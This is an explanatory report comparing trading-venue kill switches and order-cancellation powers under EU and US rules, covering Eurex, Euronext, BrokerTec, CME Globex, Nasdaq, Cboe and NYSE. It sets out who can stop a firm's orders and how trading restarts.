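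Venue rules can also extend the duty to firms that RTS 6 doesn't cover. The November 2023 exchange rules of Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, required every member to be able to cancel its orders in whole or in part, whether or not it traded by algorithm (Eurex, 2023). Euronext, which runs exchanges in several European countries, has required members to define a policy on using kill functionality if they give clients electronic access, according to an extract reproduced by Better Regulation.

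Venues must publish their policies on suspension and cancellation, including timing, procedures and how members can dispute a decision. They may keep secret their exact limits on orders per second and their circuit-breaker settings. A firm can therefore find out in advance who may cancel its orders and on what grounds. Article 18 does not expressly require venues to publish how often they have cancelled orders.

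### BrokerTec's policy

CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) applies to BrokerTec, its platform for trading European government bonds and repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. BrokerTec can cancel a single order, all of one customer's orders, or every customer's orders in one instrument. Cancelling every customer's orders goes beyond the kill functionality in Article 18, which concerns the orders of a particular member or sponsored client. Under the policy, four parties can initiate a cancellation.

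A customer can ask BrokerTec to cancel its orders. An authorised person phones the support desk and emails the terms of the orders, including the order number, price, amount and trader. Support staff check that the person has authority and that the orders have not traded, and a supervisor checks the cancellation before it goes ahead. These checks guard against impostors and cancelling the wrong order, but they take time. A firm whose systems have failed may also struggle to find the order numbers.

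BrokerTec doesn't require a technical failure before it helps a customer, but it may ask afterwards what went wrong and whether the customer's own kill functionality had stopped working. If the customer trades by algorithm, BrokerTec records the request and considers it in the customer's annual risk assessment.

BrokerTec can cancel orders when its monitoring or a call from a customer suggests that they are "duplicate or erroneous". This is wider than Article 18, because an erroneous order would qualify even if it isn't a duplicate, such as a single order at the wrong price. Support staff first confirm with the customer that the order is a mistake, and a supervisor also checks the cancellation. The policy doesn't cover what happens if the customer can't be reached or disagrees.

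BrokerTec also reserves the right to cancel orders for other reasons, such as an investigation into market abuse. In those cases it may be unable to consult the customer, because doing so could alert a suspect. Its managers must approve the cancellation and record their reasons.

**The clearing house.** If a member has defaulted and can no longer meet its obligations to the clearing house, an authorised person there can ask BrokerTec to cancel the member's orders. The request goes through the head of compliance to the head of customer support, with named substitutes in order of seniority if either is absent. BrokerTec cancels the orders before telling the member what it has done and why. Its policy lets the clearing house request cancellation directly, while Article 18 lets the clearing house request a suspension.

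The FCA or another relevant authority, such as a government's debt management office, can instruct BrokerTec to suspend an instrument or a customer. The instruction goes through the head of compliance. BrokerTec notifies the market when it suspends an instrument. When it suspends a customer, the regulator advises on what BrokerTec may tell that customer.

BrokerTec checks the individual orders when a customer requests cancellation or when it suspects a mistake, but when a clearing house asks, it cancels all relevant orders and explains later. This is reasonable if the member has already defaulted, since the member cannot pay for new trades. The policy gives clearing firms no separate way to request cancellation, although Article 18 lets them request a suspension.

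The policy sets no deadline for any of these steps. It describes blocking new orders only when a regulator orders a suspension, so after an ordinary cancellation the customer or its faulty algorithm can presumably send new orders at once. The policy doesn't explain how a suspended customer resumes trading.

BrokerTec wrote the policy while Britain was still in the EU, but the British version of Article 18 has kept the same three cases.

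### Suspension and readmission at Eurex

Under its July 2026 exchange rules, Eurex normally deletes all of a firm's orders and quotes as soon as the management board orders a suspension, and its trading system blocks new ones (Eurex, 2026). The grounds for suspending a firm therefore largely determine when Eurex may cancel its orders.

| Reason for the stop | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
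| The firm breaks conditions agreed with its clearing firm | The clearing firm, whose notice the board must act on | Until the clearing firm withdraws its notice |
| The firm fails to pay its clearing firm or provide collateral | The board, at the clearing firm's request | Until the firm makes good the failure |
| The clearing firm itself fails to pay the clearing house | The board | Until the failure ends, or the trading firm can use another clearing firm |
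| The firm disrupts trading, breaks rules or disobeys the board | The board | As long as the problem continues |
| The firm may no longer meet the conditions for admission | The board, on a justified suspicion | At most six months, followed by a decision on revoking admission |
| The firm owes exchange fees | The board | Until the firm pays |

Some of these grounds have little to do with emergencies. A firm with a sound algorithm and plenty of money could have all its orders cancelled because of an unpaid bill. The board may suspend a firm for this but doesn't have to.

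Eurex gives clearing firms a Stop Button for emergencies, which it describes as a way to limit further exposure when pre-trade controls have not prevented a problem. The clearing firm declares through the system that it will no longer clear a trading firm's transactions because the trading firm has broken agreed conditions. The board must then immediately exclude the trading firm, so the clearing firm in effect makes the decision even though the board formally issues the order.

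The clearing firm also controls the restart. When it deactivates the Stop Button, the board must lift the suspension and restore access. The clearing firm must deactivate the button once the trading firm meets the agreed conditions again. But under the Stop Button rule, the trading firm has no way to lift the stop itself, and nobody is designated to settle a disagreement over whether the conditions are met. The stop applies only to business that goes through that clearing firm, so a trading firm with a second clearing firm can continue trading through the second.

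Clearing firms can also set conditions in advance, and the system automatically sends a notice when the trading firm breaks one. As a milder response, they can have Eurex slow the rate at which the firm sends orders, or block new orders while leaving existing ones in the book, where they can still trade. Leaving those orders in place could preserve a hedge, but the clearing firm bears the risk.

A suspended firm must ensure that it can adjust or transfer its positions under the exchange's supervision, but it may not open new ones. Its clearing firm may also close the positions it clears.

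Eurex can delete a firm's orders without suspending the firm. If the firm's trading system or part of the exchange's system fails, the board may delete orders at the firm's request, and may also enter or change orders on its behalf. The firm identifies itself with a user ID and a PIN. For sponsored access, the board must delete the client's orders at the request of the client or the member if the one that needs to delete them is technically unable to do so.

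### Applying to return to Euronext

The harmonised rules that Euronext (2026) published in June 2026 treat readmission differently. Rule 2802 requires the exchange to suspend a member, wholly or partly and for a fixed term, in many circumstances, including insolvency, the loss of its licence, the end of its clearing agreement and a failure to perform its obligations to Euronext where that failure breaks the rules. The last ground is broad because members' obligations include maintaining adequate internal controls, so a firm whose controls failed to stop a faulty algorithm could fall within it.

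Rule 2802 concerns the right to trade and does not mention orders already in the book. Euronext must still be able to cancel those orders, because Article 18 applies to it as well as to Eurex. A suspended member may trade only to close its own and its clients' positions, and only as far as the rules allow.

The member can apply at any time to have the suspension lifted. It must supply whatever information Euronext requires, and Euronext may refuse, agree or agree with conditions. If the member is dissatisfied, Rule 2802 gives it seven days to ask for a further explanation, which Euronext must provide within another seven days. The rule does not entitle the member to return once it has fixed the problem. Euronext must also inform regulators and, where applicable, clearing houses when a suspension begins and ends.

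The Eurex Stop Button is better suited to a brief fault, because the clearing firm can reverse the stop electronically once it is satisfied. Euronext's procedure suits insolvency or a serious breach, where the exchange needs time to examine the firm. Under that procedure, a firm suspended over a software fault that it fixed in ten minutes might wait far longer for a decision on its application.

### The draft replacement for RTS 7

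The rules on kill functionality in Article 18 of RTS 7 may soon move to Article 16. ESMA sent the European Commission a draft recast of RTS 7, known as RTS 7a, on 10 April 2025, and the draft keeps the text on kill functionality but renumbers the article. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) gives two reasons for the recast, both unrelated to kill switches. Changes to MiFID II after the 2022 energy crisis called for more detailed rules on circuit breakers, and parts of RTS 7 now duplicated or conflicted with the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

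The Commission had three months to decide whether to endorse the draft recast of RTS 7, but it does not appear to have adopted it. The EU's legal database still listed RTS 7 as in force in September 2026. ESMA had said that RTS 7 would apply until the recast took effect and member states had written the changes to MiFID II into national law, so venues still have to follow Article 18.

A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reports that another part of ESMA's package, the amendments on trading-volume caps, has become law. The Commission has postponed a different part, a notification form for firms that trade with clients outside exchanges, until at least October 2027. The form is among 115 measures that the Commission considers non-essential, according to Mayer Brown's *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* (2025). Mayer Brown names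 only some of these measures. The recast of RTS 7 is not among those it names, but the Commission may have postponed it too.

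## Who can stop a firm on CME Globex, and what happens when they do?

CME Globex is the electronic trading platform of CME Group, which runs four US futures exchanges: CME, CBOT, NYMEX and COMEX. Trading firms, their clearing firms and CME's staff can all use its Kill Switch, but on different terms.

### The three levels of a kill

The smallest unit that a kill switch can stop is a Sender Comp, the identifier of a single connection through which a firm sends orders. The next level up is the execution firm, CME's term for a trading firm, which may have many Sender Comps. The top level is the legal clearing entity, CME's term for a clearing firm, which may clear for several execution firms.

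In CME Group's example, a clearing entity has two execution firms, the first with three connections and the second with four. If someone kills one of the first firm's connections, the other two keep trading. A kill on the first firm stops all three. A kill on the clearing entity stops all seven, so the second firm loses its orders even if its algorithms are working properly.

None of the three levels corresponds to an algorithm, so a firm can kill one strategy without stopping others only if that strategy has its own connection. Clearing firms can be more selective with another CME tool, the Risk Management Interface, which can block orders from a single account. According to CME Group's *Risk Management Services*, the tool can also cancel orders, but only for clearing firms that connect their own software to it.

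Each instruction can kill only one thing at a given level, so stopping two of the first firm's three connections takes two instructions, while stopping the whole firm takes one. In an emergency, the person at the screen may well choose the wider stop because it is quicker.

### Who can give the instruction

Clearing firms get access to the kill switch automatically. The staff who set a clearing firm's credit limits on Globex can kill the clearing entity, any execution firm it clears, or any of those firms' connections. They can do this only on exchanges where the clearing firm guarantees the trades. For example, an execution firm might clear its CME trades through one clearing firm and its CBOT trades through another. If the first clearing firm kills it, the execution firm can still trade on CBOT, and CME's systems will reject any attempt by the first clearing firm to stop it there.

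An execution firm needs its clearing firm's help to get access to the kill switch. According to CME Group's *Getting Started*, the clearing firm submits a form on the execution firm's behalf, and a CME account manager verifies the paperwork and coordinates with other departments. Nobody could complete these steps while an algorithm was running out of control, so the firm has to arrange access in advance. It can then kill its own connections or all of its trading, on every exchange it can access.

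Several people at an execution firm can have access, and any of them can lift a kill that a colleague imposed. If the trader and the risk officer both have access, as FIA suggests for a firm's own switch, the trader can undo the risk officer's stop. To prevent this, the firm has to withhold access from the trader or rely on its internal rules.

CME's own administrators can kill any connection, execution firm or clearing entity. They can also act on behalf of a firm's administrator, with the same rights. A firm that has lost its internet connection could presumably phone CME and have its staff impose the kill.

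Each type of administrator can see the kills the others have imposed but cannot change them. This applies to CME's staff too, at least when they act in their own role. When they act as a firm's administrator, they could presumably lift a kill the firm imposed, since administrators at the same firm can remove each other's kills. CME's description of the tool does not specify when its staff may do this.

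### When two parties kill the same connection

Suppose an execution firm's algorithm starts sending faulty orders, and the firm kills the connection. Its clearing firm can see the kill, but the execution firm could lift it at any moment. The clearing firm wants to review the position before trading resumes, so it kills the same connection too.

| Time | What happens | Kills in force | Can the connection send orders? |
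|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The execution firm kills the connection | The execution firm's | No |
| 10:02 | The clearing firm kills the same connection | Both | No |
| 10:30 | The execution firm fixes the fault and lifts its kill | The clearing firm's | No |
| 10:45 | The clearing firm is satisfied and lifts its kill | None | Yes |

At 10:30 the execution firm believes it is ready to trade, but it cannot remove the clearing firm's kill. It can only try to persuade the clearing firm to remove it. If the clearing firm had finished its review first, the connection would have stayed blocked until the execution firm removed its own kill.

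Kills at different levels are also independent. If the clearing firm had killed the whole execution firm at 10:02, all the execution firm's connections would have stopped. Lifting that kill at 10:20 would have freed every connection except the faulty one, which the execution firm's own kill would still have blocked.

This arrangement lets anyone who stopped the connection block its restart, so a forgotten kill can keep a healthy firm out of the market. CME reduces this risk by showing administrators each other's kills. Its rejection messages also show a blocked firm whether the firm itself, its clearing firm or the exchange imposed the kill, so the blocked firm knows whom to call.

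Lifting every kill restores access but not the cancelled orders. The firm has to enter those again, at whatever prices the market now offers.

### What happens after activation

New orders stop within a second, and cancellations of existing orders follow more slowly. According to CME Group, the cancellations include day orders, which expire at the end of the trading day, and "good till" orders, which can stay in the book for days or weeks. Each cancellation notice carries a code showing that a risk management tool cancelled the order, so the firm's software can tell these cancellations from its own.

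The connection stays open, and the firm's computers can still exchange the routine messages that keep it alive, but CME rejects almost everything else. CME Group lists order status requests among the blocked messages, so a firm can't use the blocked connection to check whether its last few orders are still open. CME's technical guidance tells firms to contact its operations staff instead.

CME still accepts two kinds of cancellation message from a killed firm. One cancels all the firm's quotes, and the other cancels all its orders on one matching engine. Both can cover products from several exchanges, while a kill may apply to only one. If CME blocked these messages, a firm killed on one exchange might be unable to withdraw its orders from another where it was still allowed to trade.

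### Orders that the switch misses

A kill leaves a market maker's existing mass quotes in place, but the market maker can no longer update their prices. If the market moves, other traders can buy at prices that are now too low or sell at prices that are now too high. CME also rejects requests to cancel quotes in a particular contract, but the market maker can still send the message that cancels all its quotes. If the clearing firm imposed the kill because the market maker's computers had frozen, the market maker may be unable to send that message.

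A kill also leaves good-till orders in place while a market is closed. According to CME Group, the switch does work while trading is paused and during the pre-open, when firms can enter orders before trading starts, except in the last 30 seconds before the open. If a market opens at 17:00:00 and the firm activates the switch at 16:59:40, orders already in the book stay there and may trade at the open.

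CME does not specify in its descriptions whether an existing kill cancels such orders once the market opens. A firm that has killed its trading overnight would be wise to check with CME's staff before the morning rather than assume it has no working orders.

The switch also affects only orders sent to what CME calls its core match engines. A firm needs another way to stop orders that go elsewhere. For example, CME's currency trading business, EBS, has a separate function for stopping a firm.

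CME offers all its risk management services on a "best-efforts basis", so it does not guarantee that every cancellation will work. It also gives no maximum time for cancelling orders.

### When CME closes the connection instead

Staff at CME's Global Command Center can also cut off a firm's access by closing its ports or blocking its IP addresses. They can do this to protect the exchange's markets and systems. CME Group's examples are repeated failed logins, invalid orders and requests to resend data. None of these examples covers an algorithm that is losing large sums through valid orders.

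Globex automatically closes a connection's main and backup ports on the fifth invalid login attempt within 60 seconds, according to CME Group's *Automated Port Closure*. In other cases the command center normally gives the firm a chance to correct the problem, but it may act without contacting the firm first.

Unlike a kill, a port closure shuts the connection but leaves orders in the book unless the firm has enabled cancel on disconnect. Even then, good-till orders may remain, because CME Group describes the feature as covering only day and session orders.

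Suppose a firm has 300 day orders and 50 good-till orders in the market when the command center closes its port. Cancel on disconnect, if enabled, cancels the day orders but leaves the good-till orders. Without it, all 350 remain. The firm can cancel any remaining orders with Kill Switch, if it has access, or with FirmSoft, a separate CME tool for viewing and cancelling orders. Otherwise, a registered contact has to phone the command center.

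A firm that wants to cancel orders by phone needs to prepare for the call. The command center may ask for the firm's and trader's identifiers, the account, the contract, the quantity and the time of the order. Its staff confirm the request before they cancel anything, and check afterwards that the cancellation is complete. CME advises customers to make a test call at a quiet time, and to decide which orders to cancel first according to their risk.

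CME also sets conditions for reopening an order-entry port that have no equivalent when a clearing firm lifts its own kill. Only a registered clearing firm or risk administrator can ask for the port to be reopened, and the command center must be satisfied that the behaviour has stopped. It requires a written explanation of what failed and details of how the firm will prevent a repeat. CME says reopening usually takes 5 to 15 minutes, which presumably doesn't include the time the firm needs to find the fault and write the explanation.

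The firm also pays $1,000 for each connection, up to $10,000 per incident. CME may waive the fee if the firm is not a repeat offender, monitors its trading in real time and has fixed the problem promptly.

CME now lists some futures and options for trading seven days a week, and CME Group's *Requirements and Guidelines for 24x7 Clearing* (2026) confirms that Kill Switch and FirmSoft are available throughout the week. But the command center's published support hours run from 11 a.m. on Sunday to 4:30 p.m. on Friday, Chicago time. Unless CME provides support outside those hours, a firm with a fault on Saturday would have to use the online tools itself or contact its clearing firm.

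A firm can also lose its connection to live orders when nothing has malfunctioned. If a firm enabled for weekend trading places a good-till order through a connection that runs only five days a week, the order stays live over the weekend while the connection is closed. CME therefore recommends separate seven-day connections.

### What US rules require

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, places its main requirements on exchanges. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) added three duties, which exchanges had to meet by July 2021. An exchange must have rules for market participants to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must apply its own pre-trade controls to every electronic order. It must also promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions, their causes and what has been done about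 them. FindLaw's *General requirements* reproduces the regulation.

The CFTC chose not to require any particular control. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose. The CFTC judges this by an objective standard that takes account of the exchange's products, trading volume and participants. It gives limits on order size, price collars, message throttles and daily price limits as examples of controls. When CME commented on the proposal, it listed kill switches among the controls it already had. Its Kill Switch therefore helps CME meet the principles, but CME could in theory use other tools instead.

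One of the five commissioners, Rostin Behnam, voted against the principles because he thought they required nothing new of exchanges. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, objected that exchanges depend on large traders for business and might go easy on them. An exchange might likewise hesitate to use a kill switch on one of its biggest customers. The CFTC replied that it would examine exchanges for conflicts of interest. It also doubted that traders would move to an exchange with weaker controls, partly because trading in a given futures contract tends to concentrate on one exchange. A clearing firm on Globex can also stop a large trader without waiting for CME, although it may have its own commercial reasons to hesitate.

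An exchange does not have to notify the CFTC every time a kill switch is used. If a firm kills one faulty connection before it materially affects anyone else, the exchange has no significant disruption to report. CME told the CFTC that it believed its four exchanges had experienced only three significant disruptions in the previous decade.

Separate CFTC guidance, reproduced by CustomsMobile, advises exchanges to have rules that give them broad powers to intervene in disruptions, but does not prescribe how they should do so.

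Clearing firms have more specific duties, mostly about limits. vLex's *Regulation Automated Trading*, a copy of a 2015 CFTC proposal, refers to 2012 rules that require clearing firms to screen orders automatically against risk limits. CME's Rule 982 requires them to have written procedures for monitoring accounts during the day and overnight. The procedures must also ensure that either order entry systems can apply automatic credit or position limits, or an employee enters the orders.

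The regulation in eCFR's *Financial Integrity of Transactions* comes closest to requiring clearing firms to use Kill Switch. An exchange that lets clearing firms' customers enter orders directly must provide systems that help the clearing firms manage the financial risk, and must require the firms to use them. Kill Switch is arguably one of those systems, because clearing firms can use it to limit their losses. But the regulation's only example is automated pre-trade controls, and a duty to use the systems doesn't determine when a clearing firm must stop a customer.

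CME's credit controls fit that example better, and CME enforces them for every execution firm. The system adds a firm's unexecuted orders to its net position. If the firm has bought 10 contracts, sold 5 and placed orders to buy another 20, its exposure is 25 contracts. The system converts this exposure into the same units as the limit that the clearing firm has set, and rejects new orders that would take the firm further over it. The clearing firm gets an email when the trading firm has used 50% of its limit, and again at each further 10% up to 90%.

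Unlike a kill, this control lets through orders that do not add to the exposure that is over the limit, so a firm that has bought too much can sell. A clearing firm could presumably lower a customer's limit as a milder alternative to a kill, but the customer's existing orders would stay in the book and could still trade.

Unlike the EU rules, the CFTC's principles don't require every algorithmic trading firm to be able to cancel all its orders. They affect trading firms only through the rules that exchanges adopt. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which included pre-trade controls at three stages in the life of an order, but it later withdrew the proposal.

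None of these rules requires a trading firm to get access to Kill Switch, or requires anyone to activate it in a particular situation. A firm without access can still cancel orders through its own software while that works. If the software fails, the firm has to use another CME tool or call its clearing firm or CME, and the faulty algorithm may keep trading until somebody answers.

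## Which kill switches do other US exchanges offer, and must firms use them?

The CFTC regulates CME's exchanges because they list futures, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares and in options on shares. The SEC requires brokers to block bad orders before they reach the market, but lets them decide whether to use an exchange's kill switch. Nasdaq, Cboe and NYSE each offer at least one kill switch, with different rules on who can use it and who can let the firm trade again.

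### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders to an exchange as members, or to an alternative trading system (a private market) as subscribers. It does not cover brokers that reach the exchange only through another broker, or clearing firms that provide no access.

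The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the views of its staff, list the controls that a broker needs. Its financial controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or similarity to earlier orders. Its regulatory controls must keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems, block orders in securities that a customer may not trade, and send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

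These controls must cover every order, including market makers' quotes and orders traders enter by hand. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

A kill switch is not on the list and couldn't replace the controls that are. If a client with a $5 million limit has used $4.9 million and sends an order for another $200,000, the broker must reject the order before it reaches the exchange. Some brokers asked whether they could let such an order through and cancel it immediately, a method called "chase and cancel". The SEC staff said no, because the order might trade before the cancellation took effect. A kill switch has the same weakness, since it cancels orders already in the market.

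The rule, as reproduced in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff take this to mean that the broker can monitor the controls directly and that nobody else can adjust them in real time. So neither a hedge fund that trades through the broker nor another company in the broker's group can raise the fund's credit limit during the day. The one exception is that a broker can assign specific regulatory controls, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a broker and knows the end client better. The first broker remains ultimately responsible for those controls, and it can't assign the financial ones.

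The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, says in *Market Access* that the rule effectively ended "naked" sponsored access, in which clients sent orders under a broker's identifier without passing through the broker's checks.

A broker can use an exchange's tools instead of building its own controls if it alone controls the settings and has investigated whether the tools work, rather than relying only on the exchange's assurance. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some brokers did not understand how an exchange's tools worked. Others let the exchange set their financial limits, or relied on several separate systems without considering the total across them.

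A broker can use a kill switch that its clearing firm can also trigger, despite the requirement for exclusive control. The SEC staff allow a broker to add controls that it doesn't exclusively control, as long as they come on top of the required ones.

FINRA appears to expect highly automated brokers to have considered kill switches. In its *Market Access* questions, it asks firms what controls they use, "such as kill switches", to respond when trading algorithms go wrong. A broker with other good controls could presumably answer without having a kill switch.

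### Nasdaq's automatic switch for shares

Nasdaq introduced an optional, free kill switch for shares on 1 March 2014. According to the notice published by the SEC (2014), Nasdaq had worked with other exchanges and FINRA to provide a standard level of kill switch functionality.

To use the switch, a firm sets a dollar limit for a market participant identifier (MPID), the code that shows which firm an order belongs to. A firm with several MPIDs can set limits for all, some or none of them. Trading desks that share an MPID also share its limit, so a fault at one desk can stop the others.

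Nasdaq's system emails the firm when the value of the day's trades under that MPID reaches 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the limit. If the limit is $100 million and a faulty algorithm trades $200,000 of shares every second, the first warning comes after 250 seconds and the last after 475, which is 25 seconds before the switch triggers.

The firm can change its limit at any time of day, so staff can prevent an unnecessary stop when trading is heavy but healthy. If they misread the warnings, they could also delay a stop that is needed.

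Once the value exceeds the limit, the system blocks new orders from the MPID and cancels its open orders, whatever their type or duration. The firm and Nasdaq's operations staff both receive a count of the orders cancelled and of any auction orders still in the market.

Those auction orders are the main exception. Nasdaq matches many orders at a single price when the market opens and closes, and when trading in a share resumes after a halt. It bans cancellations shortly before these auctions, and the ban also applies to the kill switch. Under the 2014 rule, the ban ran from 9:28 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:50 to 4:00 in the afternoon. If a firm passed its limit at 3:52, Nasdaq would cancel its ordinary orders at once, but its orders for the closing auction could still trade at 4:00. Nasdaq would then cancel whatever was left of them. If a fault had produced mostly auction orders, the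 kill switch could do little before the auction.

To trade again, the firm has to contact Nasdaq's operations staff, even though it chose the limit itself, and explain why the switch fired and why it is safe to reopen the MPID. The rule gives staff no test for judging the explanation, so it's unclear when they could refuse.

The rule is also unclear about what the limit measures. Nasdaq called it "net notional risk exposure", which suggests that sales offset purchases, but the rule's text refers only to the value of executed orders. If sales did offset purchases, an algorithm that bought and sold equal amounts, losing a little each time, might never reach the limit.

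Nasdaq (2020) proposed adding more optional settings to its kill switch rule. An undated Nasdaq question-and-answer sheet lists the switch as available on all three of its US stock exchanges, Nasdaq, BX and PSX. In that version, the warnings can take account of open orders as well as completed trades, which is presumably one of the later additions. Firms still choose whether to set a limit.

### Nasdaq's manual switch for options

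In October 2015 the SEC approved a kill switch for Nasdaq's options market, separate from the one for shares. Nasdaq then delayed it. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, published in January 2016, Nasdaq wanted 120 days to introduce the switch instead of 90. The notice did not affect the switch for shares, which had been due to start almost two years earlier. WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Launches Options Trading Kill Switches in Wake of Data Outages* later reported the launch of the options switch, which firms could choose whether to use.

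The options switch has no dollar limit, so someone at the firm has to decide to use it. The firm sends a message through Nasdaq's interface or contacts the exchange directly. It can ask Nasdaq to remove its quotes, cancel its orders or both. It can apply the switch to one account, connection or trader identifier, or to a group of them, but not to a single security.

Nasdaq then blocks new quotes or orders from the identifiers the firm selected. To lift the block, the firm has to speak to Nasdaq's staff, who re-enable entry. Its clearing firm can ask to be notified when entry is re-enabled, but the notice doesn't give it the power to trigger the block or delay the restart.

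### Cboe's switches

Cboe (2026) offers three manual kill switch settings on its US stock and options exchanges. A firm can cancel all its open orders, cancel all except good-till-cancelled orders, or cancel all and block new orders. None of the listed settings blocks new orders without cancelling open ones.

The settings apply to a port, which is a single connection to the exchange, so a firm with ten ports can stop one and keep using the other nine. Cboe lets customers change many port settings through its web portal without help from the trade desk. A firm can presumably lift its own block there too, which would make Cboe's switch quicker to reverse than either of Nasdaq's.

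Cboe's options exchanges also have automatic risk limits, which are optional. According to FX News Group's *Cboe Options Exchanges introduce optional risk limit control enhancements*, a new feature acts immediately in the matching engine where a firm breaches its limit and slightly later in the other engines. Until then, the firm's orders in those other engines could still trade.

The CFTC regulates the Cboe Futures Exchange because the exchange lists futures, which the Market Access Rule doesn't cover. Trading firms and clearing firms can both use its kill switch, which is also manual. It works at the level of an EFID, the code that identifies the firm behind an order. The firm using it can choose to stop futures, options on futures or both.

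A trading firm has finer control over cancellations than its clearing firm does. Under Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*, the trading firm can cancel a single order, or limit the cancellation to one connection, product, contract or clearing account. The clearing firm can act only on a whole EFID, so to stop one faulty strategy it may have to stop everything else that uses the same EFID.

A firm that connects its own software to Cboe Futures Exchange can block new orders and cancel existing ones with separate settings, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API*. Blocking new orders without cancelling existing ones might preserve a hedge, but if the firm only cancels, a running algorithm can send the orders again.

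Cboe's documents conflict on who can restart trading. Its risk management specification allows a reset only through the exchange's trade desk. But its description of the cancellation tool says a trading firm can release its own block by sending a message over its order connection, and only a clearing firm has to call the desk. A trading firm would be wise to ask Cboe which is correct before it needs the switch.

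Any block lapses at the next trading segment, so a clearing firm that is still worried about a customer has to impose it again. Otherwise, the customer's faulty algorithm may resume trading.

### NYSE's kill switch

NYSE Group runs five stock exchanges and two options exchanges on one platform, called Pillar. Its kill switch is a set of separate manual commands, according to the risk control guide from NYSE (2025):

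- Block new orders.
- Cancel ordinary orders.
- Cancel orders for an auction.
- Cancel good-till-cancelled orders.

A firm may need all four to withdraw completely. Even then, as at Nasdaq, some auction orders will remain if the exchange's deadline for cancelling them has passed.

Under Rule 7.19 in NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, a firm blocked from entering new orders can still cancel individual orders. CME rejects such cancellation requests during a kill.

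The switch can apply to a whole MPID or to a sub-identifier within it. Firms can register sub-identifiers for their trading desks, or for clients who trade under the firm's MPID. On the options exchanges, a firm can also apply the switch to only the options on one underlying security.

NYSE lets a firm give its employees different levels of access. One level allows them only to view the controls, another also lets them set limits, and the highest also lets them use the kill switch and approve a restart. A firm could give its traders the middle level and reserve the highest for risk officers. The traders could then raise a limit but not lift a block that a risk officer had imposed.

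Each of the seven exchanges applies its controls separately, so a limit on one doesn't count trading on the others. SEC staff accept that a broker can divide a client's total limit among exchanges. A $5 million limit might become $1 million on each of the five stock exchanges. A client that trades on only one exchange would then hit the limit with $4 million unused. If the broker instead set $5 million on each, the client could reach $25 million before all five stopped it.

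Brokers can also restrict the connections they give to clients. On the stock exchanges, a connection set up for direct market access rejects any request to cancel orders in bulk, presumably so that one client can't cancel other clients' orders under the same MPID. In an emergency, the client would have to cancel its orders one at a time or ask the broker to use the kill switch.

An NYSE member can now designate a floor broker to use nearly all of the exchange's risk controls, including the kill switch, for the trading that the broker does on its behalf. The member can still use the controls itself. In 2025 NYSE had stopped floor brokers from setting risk controls when they traded under another member's market participant identifier (MPID). Floor brokers and members objected that floor brokers see market changes as they happen and can adjust limits quickly. NYSE reversed the decision in February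 2026, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

### What a clearing firm can do at NYSE

On CME Globex, a clearing firm gets the kill switch automatically. On NYSE's stock exchanges, it needs the trading firm's permission, and on NYSE's other exchanges it can't have the switch. When NYSE first proposed the rule, it reasoned that it should not act on a clearing firm's instructions without the trading firm's consent, because the trading firm is the member entering the orders, according to an SEC notice. NYSE gave clearing firms a role because they bear the risk, according to another SEC notice.

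The trading firm can give its clearing firm two kinds of consent. "Read" consent lets the clearing firm see the trading firm's limits, and "write" consent lets it set some limits of its own and use the kill switch. The trading firm can give either or both, for its whole MPID or for one sub-identifier.

Once a clearing firm with write consent has blocked a trading firm, only the clearing firm can lift that block. Likewise, a clearing firm can't restart a trading firm that has stopped itself. This resembles CME's arrangement, except that it depends on the trading firm's consent, which the trading firm can change during the exchange's operating hours. NYSE notifies the clearing firm of the change by email. NYSE's guide doesn't explain whether a trading firm could escape a block already in force by withdrawing consent.

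A clearing firm could avoid this dependence by making consent a condition of its contract with the trading firm. Without that condition, the clearing firm may have no direct way to stop trades on the stock exchange, even though it guarantees them.

### Credit limits that stop a firm automatically

NYSE also offers an automatic stop, which it calls a gross credit limit. A firm can set one limit for completed trades, another for open orders and a third for both together. For each limit, the firm chooses whether a breach only triggers a notification, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels existing ones other than auction orders. A clearing firm with write consent can set its own limits and responses.

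The system adds purchases and sales together. A firm that buys $600,000 of shares and sells them for the same amount has used $1.2 million of its limit, although it no longer owns the shares. This catches an algorithm that trades back and forth without building up a position, but it may also stop a busy market maker whose systems are working properly. At CME, by contrast, a firm that has bought too much can reduce its exposure by selling.

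The credit check runs alongside the order system instead of inside it, so one or more orders beyond the limit may trade before the block takes effect. NYSE suggests firms also cap the size of each order to reduce this excess.

To restart, the firm must first bring the total back below the limit by cancelling open orders or raising the limit. If completed trades alone have used up the limit, only raising it will work that day, because those trades stay in the total. The trading firm must then approve the restart. A clearing firm with write consent must also approve if the trading firm breached the clearing firm's limit. A clearing firm with read consent must also approve if the trading firm breached its own limit.

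A trading firm that gives read consent therefore lets another party also judge whether it is safe for the firm to resume trading. This second check doesn't apply after a manual kill, because whoever imposed the block can lift it alone.

### Where use is compulsory

In its 2026 filing, NYSE confirmed that firms don't have to use its pre-trade controls or kill switch to trade there. It also warned that using them does not automatically satisfy the Market Access Rule.

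The Chicago Fed found in interviews that some trading firms skipped some checks to save time. At NYSE, however, a firm gains no speed by leaving its risk limits unset, because every order passes through the exchange's risk checks anyway.

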